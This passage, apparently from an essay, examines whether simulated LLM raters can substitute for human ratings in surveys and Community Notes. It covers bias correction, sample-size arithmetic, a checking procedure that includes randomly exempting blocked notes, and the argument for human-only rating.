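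Gains in real surveys have been small. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2025) simulated answers to questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, then corrected them with 100 human answers. Before correction, the estimates were off by 35% to 86% on average, depending on the simulation method. With the best λ, the error fell to between 3% and 5%. But combining the 100 human answers with the simulated ones was equivalent to having at most 114 human answers alone, and at most 103 on the Supreme Court question. With λ fixed at 1, the combination was equivalent to 57 to 68 human answers on average, which is worse than using the 100 human answers without the simulation.

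The models in that study were small and are now old, but a much larger project gained about as little from simulations. In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) proposed treating human responses as the gold standard and simulations as extra information. They added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the combination was worth at most 11,275 human decisions, according to Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) in *This human study did not involve human subjects*. By the rule of thumb, gains of this size imply correlations of at most about 0.35.

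The gains are small partly because people sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, which makes them hard for even a good model to predict, and partly because simulated people are too alike. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that synthetic respondents make some answers look nearly universal. If every persona gives the same answer, the simulation can't help predict which people will differ.

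Most of the benefit of combining simulated and human ratings comes from the human ones, which remove the simulation's bias. Krsteski and colleagues found that, with a fixed number of human answers, using most of them to correct that bias gave better estimates than using them all to train the simulator.

### Why the correction doesn't settle one text

The −0.08 in the example is an average over 200 texts. People may have rated every text 0.08 lower than the simulation did, or rated half of them 0.30 lower and the other half 0.14 higher. In the second case, a text with a simulated approval of 0.62 really has an approval of 0.32 or 0.76, and the corrected figure of 0.54 is wrong either way. Subtracting 0.08 from every text's simulated approval also leaves their order unchanged, so a note that the simulation wrongly ranked first stays first.

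A designer could try to learn which kinds of texts the simulation overrates, but what they learn may not apply to a new text. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, studied how to estimate averages for many tasks with few human labels for each. Using one correction for all the tasks causes bias if the model's errors differ even mildly between them. Their method learns from other tasks how to rescale the model's scores, but it still needs some human labels for each task, so it can't be applied to a note that nobody has rated.

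The other option is to apply the formula to the raters of a single note. This means simulating thousands of conservatives and comparing some of them with the real ones who rated it. The simulation would then have to predict which conservatives like the note, not just how much conservatives like it on average. Song and colleagues cite a result that, if the data follow a bell curve, simulation improves an estimate from n human ratings only when the correlation between simulated and human ratings is above 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.35 for ten ratings. A note with ten ratings from a mix of raters already has about as many as it needs for a real verdict, so the simulation would replace very few human ratings.

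### A checking procedure

Many researchers check once that a simulation matches people reasonably well, then use it in place of people on related questions. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can't rule out systematic errors, because a small average error can hide an error that depends on party. They cite a demonstration in which a model labeled 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals computed from its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

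A platform that uses simulated ratings should therefore look for specific failures:

1. *Recruit human raters from each camp.* This detects a simulation that is wrong about one side. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, found synthetic surveys especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The platform should assign texts to these raters instead of letting them choose.
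2. *Use texts from the writer that is actually in use.* This detects mistakes that the writer and the simulation share, such as overestimating how much a rewrite will please conservatives. The sample should consist of drafts that the system selected, because selection favors the ones it overrates.
3. *Report results by camp and topic.* This detects errors that cancel out in the overall average, for example if the simulation is too generous to notes about immigration and too harsh on notes about vaccines.
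4. *Exempt a random share of texts from screening.* This detects good texts that the screening model blocks.
5. *Repeat the check after each model change.* This detects a correction that no longer fits. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) warns that results from synthetic respondents may change with the model or the wording of the prompt.

Estimating results separately for each camp and topic takes the most human ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 0.4, it takes about 246 to estimate one camp's average on one topic to within ±0.05. Two camps and five topics would take about 2,460, or about 1,850 when combined with simulated ratings that have a correlation of 0.5 with the human ones.

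Topics shouldn't all get the same number of human ratings. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) gives the example of a survey about paying more for an oat-milk latte and banning gas stoves. A model might predict individual answers to the first question well but give uniform or misleading answers to the second, where human answers are therefore more valuable. If opinion is equally spread on two topics, the standard rule from survey sampling divides the human ratings in proportion to √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between simulated and human ratings on a topic. With correlations of 0.8 and 0, a budget of 160 ratings would be split 60 to 100. The designer doesn't know the correlations in advance, so must first estimate them with a small pilot on every topic.

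After a model change, the cheapest first step is to run the new version on texts that people have already rated. If its errors differ from the old version's, the old correction is out of date. Smaller errors may mean that the new model is better or that it was trained on those ratings, so the platform also needs some new human ratings.

### Letting blocked notes through

The fourth step is the only one that produces ratings for notes the screen would have blocked. It has to exempt notes at random, because if the platform lets through only borderline notes, it learns nothing about the ones the model confidently rejects, which may include its worst mistakes. These notes should be exempt only from the helpfulness screen, not from the spam and abuse filters. Raters shouldn't know which notes are exempt, and no other model should delete these notes before enough people have rated them.

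Human ratings of even a very small share of blocked notes can be informative. In four weeks, X's Community Writer drafted notes on about 67,800 posts but submitted none of those notes. Suppose X had submitted a random 1% of them, or 678, and raters from both camps had approved 20. That would suggest that screening had blocked about 2,000 good notes, with a plausible range of roughly 1,300 to 3,100. X published the writer's notes on 946 other posts in that time, so a 3% error rate among blocked notes could mean that the screen stops more good notes than it lets through. At ten ratings per note, the test would take about 6,800 ratings.

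The platform can also use the exempt notes to improve the screen. Each blocked note had a 1% chance of exemption, so the platform can count each exempt note 100 times when it retrains the model, to represent all the blocked notes. With only 20 approved notes, however, the model would learn mostly from chance features of those 20. Exempting 1% of blocked notes is enough to measure how many good notes the screen blocks, but retraining needs a larger share or several months of data.

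### Should only people rate?

Even a simulation that passed all these checks would face an objection of principle. Li and colleagues want both people and AI systems to write notes but only people to rate them. Their argument has four steps:

1. People trust a Community Note because of who evaluated it, not because of who wrote it.
2. The evaluators earn that trust because they are a diverse group of people making a collective judgment.
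3. A simulated rater isn't a member of that group, however accurately it predicts what the members would say.
4. So if simulated ratings decided which notes appeared, the notes would lose the trust that makes them useful.

Li and colleagues assert the first step, a claim about readers' psychology, without testing it. Readers might instead trust a note because it explains the problem and links to a good source. An experiment could show all readers the same notes, telling half that people from both sides had approved them and the other half that a model had predicted that approval. If both halves trusted the notes equally, the argument would fail at this step.

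The third step is stronger, and pollsters make a similar point. Deane (2026), in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, writes that real people, not machines, answer Pew's surveys. Pew accepts that AI may get better at imitating people's answers, but considers asking real people a core part of polling. It would be false to call something a poll if nobody had answered it, or to say that contributors had approved a note they had never seen. A platform could avoid the false claim by labeling the approval as predicted, but readers might then trust the notes less, which is what Li and colleagues fear.

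One reply is that models already influence what gets published, since people can't approve a note that a model has blocked. Li and colleagues themselves suggest screening notes before people rate them, for example by grouping near-identical notes and showing raters a small, varied selection. Miller and colleagues describe a system that screens far more heavily, and they too stress that all notes remain subject to human raters. Screening is consistent with human control over approval if a model can only block notes, because people still approve everything that readers see. But a screen that blocked most corrections of one party's politicians would make Community Notes one-sided even if both camps had approved every published note. The human-only rule doesn't prevent this, which is a further reason to exempt a random share of notes from screening and publish the results.

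Another objection to the second step is that volunteer raters don't represent the public, which is fair, since a minority of contributors does most of the rating. Some researchers see simulation as a remedy for such gaps. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Jackson and colleagues to use language models to collect data on small minorities and other hard-to-reach groups. But a simulator trained on volunteers' ratings inherits their biases, and a prompted persona has biases of its own. Checking either one requires ratings from people in the missing groups, and a platform that can recruit them could let them rate notes directly.

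The strongest objection to the human-only rule is that many notes never get enough ratings to be published, and some of them are surely good. If nobody has time to rate a good note, the rule harms readers who believe the false post. R Street's estimate of unpublished AI notes reflects this concern, although it assumes that people would supply the missing ratings.

Simulated approval would be a poor solution, however, because it relies on verdicts about single notes, which prediction-powered inference can't correct. Li and colleagues suggest getting more use out of human ratings instead, by reusing a note that people have already approved when the same false claim reappears in a new post. A model would match the note to the post and perhaps adapt it slightly. The match could be wrong, and notes on posts that don't need them could damage trust, so Li and colleagues propose letting people vote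 against the match separately from the note.
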